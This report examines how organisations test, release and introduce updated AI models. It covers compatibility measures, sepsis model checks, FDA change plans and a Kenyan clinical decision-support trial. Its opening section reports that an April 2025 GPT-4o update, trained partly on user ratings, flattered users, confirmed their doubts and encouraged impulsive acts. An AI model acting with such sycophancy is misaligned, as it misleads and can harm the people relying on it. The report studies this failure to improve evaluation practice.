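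On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively agreeable, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI trains such models by having them write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the model's agreeableness. It called this an early assessment and did not establish how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said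 it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured agreeableness. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor check on this change because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval. A version that had learned to please people would do well in both. Ratings are still useful for finding problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and an organisation can send those answers to experts, as it can with overrides. But to decide whether a new version is better, it needs a source of right answers other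 than users' ratings.

An organisation that only uses a language model should take the same care when it changes the model's standing instructions. Suppose a hospital adds an instruction to be more supportive because doctors found the model's criticism irritating. The doctors may then rate the model higher even though it points out fewer of their mistakes. The hospital could test for this by giving both versions the same cases, each with a doctor's wrong diagnosis attached, and counting how often each version identifies the error.

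### Checks before release

A hospital should first test the new version on local cases that were not used to train it, preferably more recent ones. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 of the sepsis model on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. During the test, the model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. A hospital replacing an older version can run both on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did, but unlike them it should hide the new version's output from clinicians until that version has passed. It should also count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, since users may have learned to rely on the model in those cases.

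A model's measured performance can depend on how the right answer is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same visits. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital should therefore choose the definition that fits its purpose before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose the one that makes the model look best.

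A hospital that changes versions also needs to retest its alert threshold. Epic suggested thresholds between 5 and 8 for version 1. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 on version 2 would have flagged about 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those flags would have been correct. A hospital that installed version 2 and kept its old threshold of 6 could overwhelm its staff with alerts on the first day.

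Performance often differs between groups of patients in ways that an overall figure doesn't show. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two thirds of all visits, the patient went home from that department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They were probably easy to rank below the others, which raised the overall figure. That figure therefore overstates how well the model ranks the patients a ward doctor sees.

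Both studies of version 2 also compared results by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Wong and colleagues found no large differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. Even equal AUROCs, however, don't guarantee that a single threshold will treat groups equally. If one group's scores all run ten points lower than another's, the model can rank patients equally well within each group and still miss a larger share of sepsis cases in the first group. The hospital should therefore compare missed cases and false alarms by group at the threshold it plans to use.

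Small groups limit what such a comparison can show. One group at Mass General Brigham had only 36 sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. The hospital could collect more cases before release or keep checking that group afterwards, but it shouldn't report that the model treats the group fairly just because it found no clear difference.

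The last check is to test the model and its users together again, because a more accurate model leaves less room for users to improve on it. The test should use the new version's own errors and the display that users will have at work. The organisation can then compare the results with those of the new version alone and those of the old version with its users. If the new version does better alone but worse with its users, the display, the training or the review procedure needs to change before release.

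Barey recommends trying the model in live use after it has passed its own tests, as MetroHealth did. A hospital could start with a few randomly chosen wards and compare them with the rest, which would also show whether patients benefit. It should decide in advance which results would stop the release, including concerns from experienced users. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trials look good.

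The organisation also needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. A hospital that has deleted the old model, or has nobody on duty with the authority to restore it, could take much longer.

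## Introducing a refined model to people who know the old one

A new version of a model can be more accurate than the old one and still lead to worse decisions. People who have worked with a model for a year may have learned where it fails, so they check its output there and accept it elsewhere. If the new version fails in other places, they will check the wrong cases until they learn its weaknesses too.

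### A more accurate model and fewer right decisions

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to work out how much 1,000 claimants should receive. The old version is right on the 800 claims from people with one steady job and wrong on the 200 from people with irregular work. Caseworkers can easily tell these claims apart, so they accept the output on the 800 and decide the 200 themselves. They get 150 of those right, which makes 950 right decisions.

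The new version is right on 740 of the 800 claims the old one got right and 120 of the 200 it got wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. Caseworkers who keep their habits accept the 60 new errors. They gain nothing from the 120 corrected outputs, because they still decide all 200 of those claims themselves and get 150 right. Their total is 740 + 150, or 890, correct decisions.

The break-even test would not reveal this loss. If the caseworkers' mistakes on irregular claims are unrelated to the model's, they catch 60 of its 140 errors and wrongly change 30 of its 860 right outputs. Their *c*/*f* ratio is about 12, twice what they need, so they improve on the new model alone. But the same caseworkers made better decisions with the old model, so the office also has to compare their results with each model.

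An average over all staff could hide the problem too. Caseworkers who accept every output go from 800 right decisions to 860 with the new version, while those who knew the old version well go from 950 to 890. If the office has equal numbers of each, its average stays at 875.

The knowledgeable caseworkers can recover only if they can recognise the new errors. Suppose all 60 concern people who have recently moved house. Caseworkers can learn to decide those claims themselves and, at their usual 75% accuracy, will get 45 right. If they also learn which irregular claims the new version gets right, the total reaches 965. But if the claims behind the new errors look like any other claim from someone with a steady job, the caseworkers can't do better than accept all 800 outputs, since the new version is right on 92.5% of them. Even if they learn which irregular claims the new version gets right,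 they will reach only 920, so the office should keep the old version.

While the caseworkers are learning the new version, they make 60 fewer right decisions per 1,000 claims than they did with the old one. Afterwards they make 15 more per 1,000. If learning it takes 1,000 claims, they need another 4,000 to make up the loss. An office that updates the model again before then may never benefit.

### Compatibility

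Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of this problem. They call it compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the benefits office, the new version gets 740 of the 800 claims that the old version got right, so its compatibility is 92.5%. This can't be calculated from the two accuracies, 80% and 86%, alone. With the same accuracies, compatibility could be 100% if the new version made no new errors, or as low as 82.5% if all 140 of its errors fell among the 800 claims that the old version got right.

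An overall compatibility figure can also hide a problem that affects only some users. If one team handles 200 of the 800 claims and all 60 new errors fall on that team, compatibility is 70% for them and 100% for everyone else. Microsoft's general-audience article *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who finds a model most helpful with older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors on those patients, and nobody tells her. The workshop paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) therefore also defines local compatibility, which considers only the cases in which a particular user trusts the model. A new error matters less if the user would have checked that case anyway.

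They tested the effect of updates on people with an online game. Paid workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves and could only learn to recognize the cases where Marvin failed, such as blue squares. For each of 150 objects, a player either accepted Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or used a button that always found the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer would earn nothing on average.

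Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which failed only on some of the objects the old version had failed on, such as small blue squares, and their results improved. Others got an incompatible update, which also failed on objects the old version had got right. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

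The payments made new errors especially costly. A player who accepts one ends up 20 cents worse off than before the update, because they miss the 4-cent reward and pay a 16-cent penalty. An output that becomes right adds only 4 cents, and only once the player learns it is safe to accept. The researchers chose these payments to imitate high-stakes work. An incompatible update would do less damage where a wrong decision loses about as much as a right one gains.

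It is hard to predict whether professionals would suffer more or less than the players. The players saw the result after every decision, so they could adapt within 75 objects, while a caseworker may wait months to find out that a payment was wrong. But few real models fail by a rule as simple as "blue squares", so many professionals may never have learned where the old version failed and would have less knowledge to lose.

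### How compatible ordinary updates are

Bansal and colleagues also measured the compatibility of updates on three real datasets. For each, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using either logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, or a simple neural network. The table gives averages over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Type of model | AUROC, old | AUROC, new | Compatibility |
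|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an offender commit another crime? | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every new version ranked cases better than the old one, yet each got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old one had got right, so training on more data doesn't guarantee compatibility. A typical update is probably less disruptive than these were, because few organisations replace a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000.

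A new version with a compatibility of 40%, the lowest figure, can be more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. AUROC measures ranking, while compatibility depends on the final yes-or-no prediction, so some of these new versions may have ranked people better without making more correct predictions.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers usually train a model to minimise its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. If the right answer *y* is 1 or 0, and the model gives the answer 1 a probability of *p*, the usual loss for one case is

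L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This formula ignores the old version. Bansal and colleagues add a term, *D*, that they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λD

*D* equals *L* if the old version got the case right, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses λ, the weight on new errors. Suppose the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, so that *L* is about 0.92. With λ set at 2, the loss stays at 0.92 if the old version was wrong, but triples to 2.75 if the old version was right. Training therefore gives more weight to keeping the old version's successes than to fixing its failures, which is why the new version may be less accurate overall.

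The researchers varied λ on all three datasets to see how much performance they had to give up for compatibility. With logistic regression, they could raise compatibility partway with little loss in AUROC, but raising it further reduced AUROC more. They also tried training the new version to match the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old version was less accurate and badly calibrated.

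A developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. Suppose the benefits office can choose between the new version described above and one that is right on 792 of the 800 steady-job claims but only 48 of the 200 irregular ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Compatibility | Right decisions with old habits | Right decisions once users know the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | | 950 | 950 |
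| New | 86% | 92.5% | 890 | 965 |
| New, trained for compatibility | 84% | 99% | 942 | 960 |

The more compatible but less accurate version gives 52 more right decisions per 1,000 while caseworkers keep their old habits, and 5 fewer once they have learned the new version. The office should therefore prefer it unless caseworkers will handle at least ten times as many claims after learning the new version as while learning it. The last column also assumes that caseworkers learn to recognise every error, which is optimistic and favours the more accurate version.

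*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the formula by fitting the penalty to each user, since an error matters more to someone who often sees that kind of case. In one test, personalisation improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 4% for some users and about 60% for another. These "users" were categories of people in a dataset, such as wives and unmarried people, so the test can't show whether real users would make better decisions.

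### Whether users notice an update

If an organisation changes a model without telling anyone, users can adapt only if they notice. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether they do. Its 252 participants each did eight searches, looking for the person in an American Civil War portrait among photographs chosen by a face-recognition model. For each search, the software randomly used either a Microsoft model released in 2017 or one released in 2021. From the second search on, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

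Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. They thought it had changed in 57% of the comparisons where it had and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Yet the old model returned 378 photographs per search on average and the new one 20, and participants could see the number for both searches when they compared them.

Participants did rate the new model as more accurate, giving it 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. They seem to have noticed better results without concluding that the model was different. Most searches used a new portrait, so participants could easily attribute a better result to an easier photograph. A nurse who sees different patients every day has the same difficulty, though she has far more experience with her model than these participants had with theirs.

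The better model helped participants find 63% of the matches in their results, compared with 56% for the old model, but did not significantly change how often they accepted a false match. Mohanty and colleagues consider this a minimal improvement, which may be too harsh because these percentages leave out matches that the model never showed. The new model's results contained 76% of the true matches and the old model's 54%. Multiplying the figures suggests that participants found about 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old one. The calculation is rough, but people can benefit from a better model without knowing they have it, at least when it mainly adds right answers to a list they check themselves.

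The team also followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. The site had added the new model and let users switch between the two, without any explanation of how they differed. Over two weeks, users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some preferred the old model for its longer lists, and one found a match with it that the new model had missed.

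Without an explanation, the users invented their own. One thought the old model relied more on hats, and another suspected the new one could read text on the photographs. Some believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time. We can't tell from ten enthusiasts how common such theories are, but a user who acts on a wrong theory will check the wrong cases.

An update can also change a model's explanations without changing its answers. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes two experiments on this, in which participants predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. Halfway through, the researchers announced that they had updated the model. Every participant in an experiment received the same predictions, but some now saw explanations that cited different features than before. For example, the model might first explain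 a loan prediction by the borrower's state and the month of the loan, and later by income and credit score.

Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on how often participants followed the model. In the loan experiment, participants' stated trust and satisfaction rose when the explanations moved closer to what people generally believe about loans, and fell when they moved further away. An organisation that surveyed its users after such an update could therefore mistake a more agreeable explanation for a better model.

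### Whether an announcement deserves trust

Telling users about an update may restore trust after a run of errors. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) describes a test of this with 300 people. Half identified shapes and half identified animals, with help from a simulated AI. Some items were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals that participants could not identify on their own. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

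Before the last ten, four groups each received a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better or an announcement that its underlying model had been upgraded. A fifth group got no message. During the bad spell, average trust on a seven-point scale had fallen from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. Without a message, it recovered only partly. After the upgrade announcement, it rose above its starting level, ending about 0.7 points higher than without a message. An apology also helped, while a promise did little and a denial was the least effective.

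There was no real update, and the AI was equally accurate in every group. The announcement still made people trust the AI more than they had at the start, though it included no test results or other evidence to justify the increase.

Some recovery in trust would have been reasonable. If a developer has found and repaired the fault behind a run of errors, telling users gives them a good reason to discount those errors, provided the repair is real and someone has tested it. Pareek and colleagues did not include a group in which the AI announced an update and kept failing, so their experiment can't show how soon people would stop believing a false announcement.

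Users may also judge the new version by the cases they know best. In the experiment, the odds that participants accepted the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times higher if it had just been right on a familiar one. Judging the AI this way is sensible if it is about equally accurate on both. But a developer who refines a model from users' complaints mostly fixes errors that users can see. Users may then trust the model more in the cases they can't judge, where it may not have improved.

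An announcement deserves trust to the extent that it helps users decide when to follow the model. The benefits office could do harm just by announcing, truthfully, that the new version is more accurate. If the announcement persuades caseworkers to accept every output, they will get 860 decisions right, even fewer than the 890 they would get right by keeping their old habits. If the office instead warns caseworkers that the new version often fails for people who have recently moved, and the caseworkers decide those people's 60 claims themselves, they will get 935 right.

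### Releasing the new version

None of these experiments tested a complete procedure for releasing an update. They do suggest what one should contain, beginning with a comparison of the two versions on the same cases. For the benefits office, the results look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 80 |

The office then looks for something the 60 new errors have in common that caseworkers can recognise, such as a recent change of address. It needs enough test cases to find such patterns. If one kind of new error occurs on average once in 200 claims, a test of 200 claims has a 37% chance of missing it, while a test of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. If the errors have nothing recognisable in common, a warning won't help, and the office should ask the developer for a more compatible version or keep the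 old one.

Users need to know where the model's behaviour changed and how to respond. A useful notice to caseworkers might tell them to decide claims from recent movers themselves, and name the kinds of irregular work on which the new version is now reliable. It should also mention any change to the threshold or the meaning of the score. Bansal and colleagues warn that developers often can't summarise the differences between two versions in terms people understand, and that experts can't retrain for every frequent update. An organisation can reduce this burden by combining small changes into one release, unless one of them corrects a dangerous fault.

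Practice should focus on the cases where the new version differs from the old. Among 30 ordinary claims, caseworkers would see about two new errors. Among 30 claims drawn at random from the 180 in the table where only one version was right, they would see about ten new errors and about 20 claims that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. They need both kinds because the benefit of the new version comes from accepting outputs they used to reject.

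The office can then release the new version to a few randomly chosen teams and compare their decisions with those of the other teams. Anyone who works in more than one team should see on the screen which version produced the output. Letting users switch between versions, as the portrait website did, would help them discover the differences. But switching takes time, and a caseworker could choose whichever output agrees with her.

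The office should measure catch and false-override rates at release and again a few weeks later. In the example, the catch rate of caseworkers who keep their old habits falls from 75% to 43%. If it recovers by the second test, they are probably learning the new version's weaknesses. If the teams with the new version still make fewer right decisions than the others, more practice may not help, and the office should consider going back to the old version.

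Going back to an old version is easiest early on, because for people who have adapted to the new version, going back is another update. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because it still had the earlier version. In the caseworker example, the old version is right on 740 of the 860 cases that the new version gets right, so the compatibility of going back is only 86%. Caseworkers who had learned to accept the new version's output on some irregular claims would have to stop accepting it.

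### Planned changes to medical devices

A hospital may have less control over updates to an AI system it buys as a medical device, because the manufacturer changes the model. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on how to do this for devices that use AI. After clearance or approval, the manufacturer can update the software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA guidance also describes when a change still requires a new submission.

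Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, an article on the December 2024 version of the guidance, lists three parts of a plan: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners, test each version on images it has not seen, and release only versions that detect at least as much disease as the previous one.

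Such a rule protects patients from a version that performs worse on its own, but not from one that leads its users to make more mistakes. The benefits office's new model would meet a rule that required at least 80% accuracy, even though caseworkers who kept their old habits would make 60 more mistakes per 1,000 claims. A manufacturer could add a minimum level of compatibility to its plan, or test each new version with people who know the old one.

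The guidance includes obligations on labelling, the information that comes with a device. However, the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A hospital should therefore check the device's labelling and its contract to see what the manufacturer will tell users about each change, and when. A notice that accuracy has risen from 80% to 86% may be true but not help a doctor recognise any new errors. The hospital could ask for a list of the kinds of case that got worse, a visible version number and enough warning to train its staff. The hospital's own tests before release would also reveal new errors, even if the manufacturer reported only the overall accuracy.

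## A deployment followed through: AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has worked through most of these steps with one system. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. The clinician makes a judgment, the model reviews it, and the clinician decides whether to accept the model's advice. Penda has changed the tool's instructions, threshold and display, coached its users, and twice compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

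### The users and version 1

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, not a doctor. Clinical officers in Kenya study for three years and spend a fourth as supervised interns before they may diagnose and prescribe on their own. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask. The officers examine the patient, while the model receives only their notes, and they can reject anything it suggests.

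Version 1, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer pressed a button in the patient's record and chose a short summary, a treatment plan or a full review. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Some officers asked only about complex or unclear cases and skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but an officer who is wrongly confident about a case won't see the advice.

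Officers rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The physician panel in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) was more critical. It examined 1,469 visits in which officers had asked for the full review. The panel considered 86% of the responses helpful but found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8%, most often an unsuitable drug. Officers changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of visits.

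In the same review, officers acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the beneficial ones, which gives a catch rate of 0.42 and a false-override rate of 0.78. These figures probably reflect a reluctance to change plans more than a preference for bad advice, even though at face value they imply that the officers would have done better by accepting everything. Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, while beneficial advice usually called for a change, which skews the comparison.

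### From a button to an alert

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which was introduced in January 2025 and runs automatically. Whenever the officer moves on from an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can then leave her plan unchanged.

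Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. It first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because, without it, officers waited in case a warning was coming. It set the threshold for a red alert by describing in the model's standing instructions what deserves one, with examples, whereas the threshold at Stanford was a number. Missing vital signs deserve a red alert, but many gaps in the patient's history do not, because they set off too many alerts in early tests.

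Some faults appeared only in real use. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool flagged children's notes that lacked a blood pressure reading, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda also found, by watching officers at work, that advice came too late when many people used the system at once. It rewrote the software to cut the average response time to under three seconds.

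Version 1 was already using GPT-4o by mid-2024, so this refinement mainly changed the instructions, the threshold and the form of the output. Because Penda did not randomly assign officers to the two versions, it is impossible to say how much better version 2 was or which changes mattered.

### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups (20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. The first month was for learning and repairs, and the main comparison began on 1 March.

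To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which officers had the tool or what the study was about. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results for the main period, with error rates calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

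| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

When two physicians read the same notes, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether there was an error. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a benefit than to create one, because it adds wrongly counted errors to both groups. A preference for fuller notes would be a bigger problem. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and the physicians could judge only what the notes contained. If an officer listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down, a physician may count an error. The tool might prompt her to write it down,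 and the physician would then count no error, although the child received the same care.

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* also suggests that the reductions are inflated, because the baseline error rates were unusually high and the measure of diagnostic errors was nonstandard. The definition of a treatment error does seem to have included many minor faults, since more than half of all visits had one.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this involvement could have affected the results, but the study still needed an independent check.

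Officers also spent longer on visits with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, 1,000 visits would take about 57 more hours.

### Getting officers to act on red alerts

Penda tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. It could also track this for officers without the tool, because the software checked their notes silently. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Some officers didn't realize how serious a red alert was. Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs.

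In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached other officers. Training sessions discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Officers learned to write their notes while the patient was still there. Managers told each officer how often their visits were left in red and how that compared with their colleagues' rates, and praised those who did well. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

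The tool's effect on errors also seemed to grow. In the first month, it reduced treatment errors by 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%. Afterwards, it reduced them by 13% and 16%. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment, which is plausible. But Penda had also just made the alerts faster and more reliable, and the officers had gained a month's practice. The differences between the two periods are also small enough to be due to chance. Coaching a random half of the officers who had the tool would have separated the effect of coaching from that of the other changes.

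A target of this kind rewards officers for following the model whether or not it is right, because giving in to a wrong alert lowers an officer's rate just as accepting a correct one does. At Penda this probably did more good than harm, since a later review found that most red alerts were sound. With a less accurate model, the same target would encourage automation bias. An organisation could avoid this by having a physician check a sample of unresolved alerts and excluding from the rate those the officer was right to reject.

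A green tick can also mislead officers. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green. Errors are less likely when the response is green, but an officer who takes green as approval of the plan will still miss many of them.

Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place. The share of their visits in which the model's first response on at least one part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. The study concludes that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes, the opposite of the deskilling feared in colonoscopy. This may be right, but the alerts came from the model, so officers may partly have learned what to write to avoid them. Penda could test this by switching the tool off for some of these officers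 and having physicians observe their visits.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether patients benefited. The trial began enrolling patients four days after the 2025 study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

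The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned the patients, and physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

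After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because patients with and without the tool were distributed unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it. For example, the tool might lower failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If the first clinic sees 60% of the patients with the tool and 30% of those without it, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it, even though the tool reduced failures at both clinics.

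The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, but it is uncertain. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial did not establish that the tool prevents treatment failure, though a modest benefit remains possible.

Expert physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and tended to rate the officers' decisions higher with the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for completeness (1.24 to 2.27). These results agree with the 2025 study and come from a separate panel, but they have a similar weakness, since officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. The trial found no clear improvement in more specific measures, including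 the correct use of antibiotics, the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, and the referral of malnourished children. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the physicians considered the officer's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Even if every refusal was unjustified, more than two-thirds of the unjustified decisions involved advice the officer had followed at least partly. Under-reliance was the more common problem. The review provides little evidence on whether expertise protects patients from bad alerts, because only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to compare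 experienced officers with beginners.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the trial shows AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. But only 31 of the patients analysed died or went to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without it, and according to the trial paper, the trial had little power to detect rare harms.

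### Better decisions without a measured gain for patients

One explanation is that treatment failures were too rare for a trial of this size. The researchers planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which optimistically assumed that a tool that advises clinicians would halve the failure rate. They say that failures were less common than expected, but the rate in the group without the tool was 2.0%, as they had assumed. If the tool actually reduced the odds of failure by 23%, a trial with this much uncertainty would find a significant result only about three times in ten.

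The 2025 study suggests that even 23% may be too much to expect. Suppose every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and the tool prevents 13% of those errors. If the errors it prevents are as dangerous as the rest, failures will fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting that difference would take about 134,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, 139,000. The reduction could be larger if red alerts stop the most dangerous errors, or smaller if many failures don't result from treatment errors.

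Many illnesses also get better whatever the clinician does. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a feverish or infectious illness. In the 2025 study, about 96% of the patients who answered a follow-up call felt better after eight days, with or without the tool. Physicians had found treatment errors in at least half of the visits, so most of those errors can't have prevented a quick recovery.

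That doesn't make all the errors harmless. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will probably recover on time, and the harm, such as the cost or the spread of resistant bacteria, appears elsewhere or later. The trial found that antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents. Njeri describes a baby with a stuffy nose whose fast heart rate set off a yellow alert. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, 14 days might have been too short for anyone to notice. Other errors, such as leaving out advice the patient already knows, probably matter very little.

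Officers also left much of the good advice unused. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas the 2025 study measured its main results while Penda was coaching officers and comparing their rates. Fuller use of the advice might have produced a larger effect, but the trial can't show by how much, because it did not vary the encouragement officers received.

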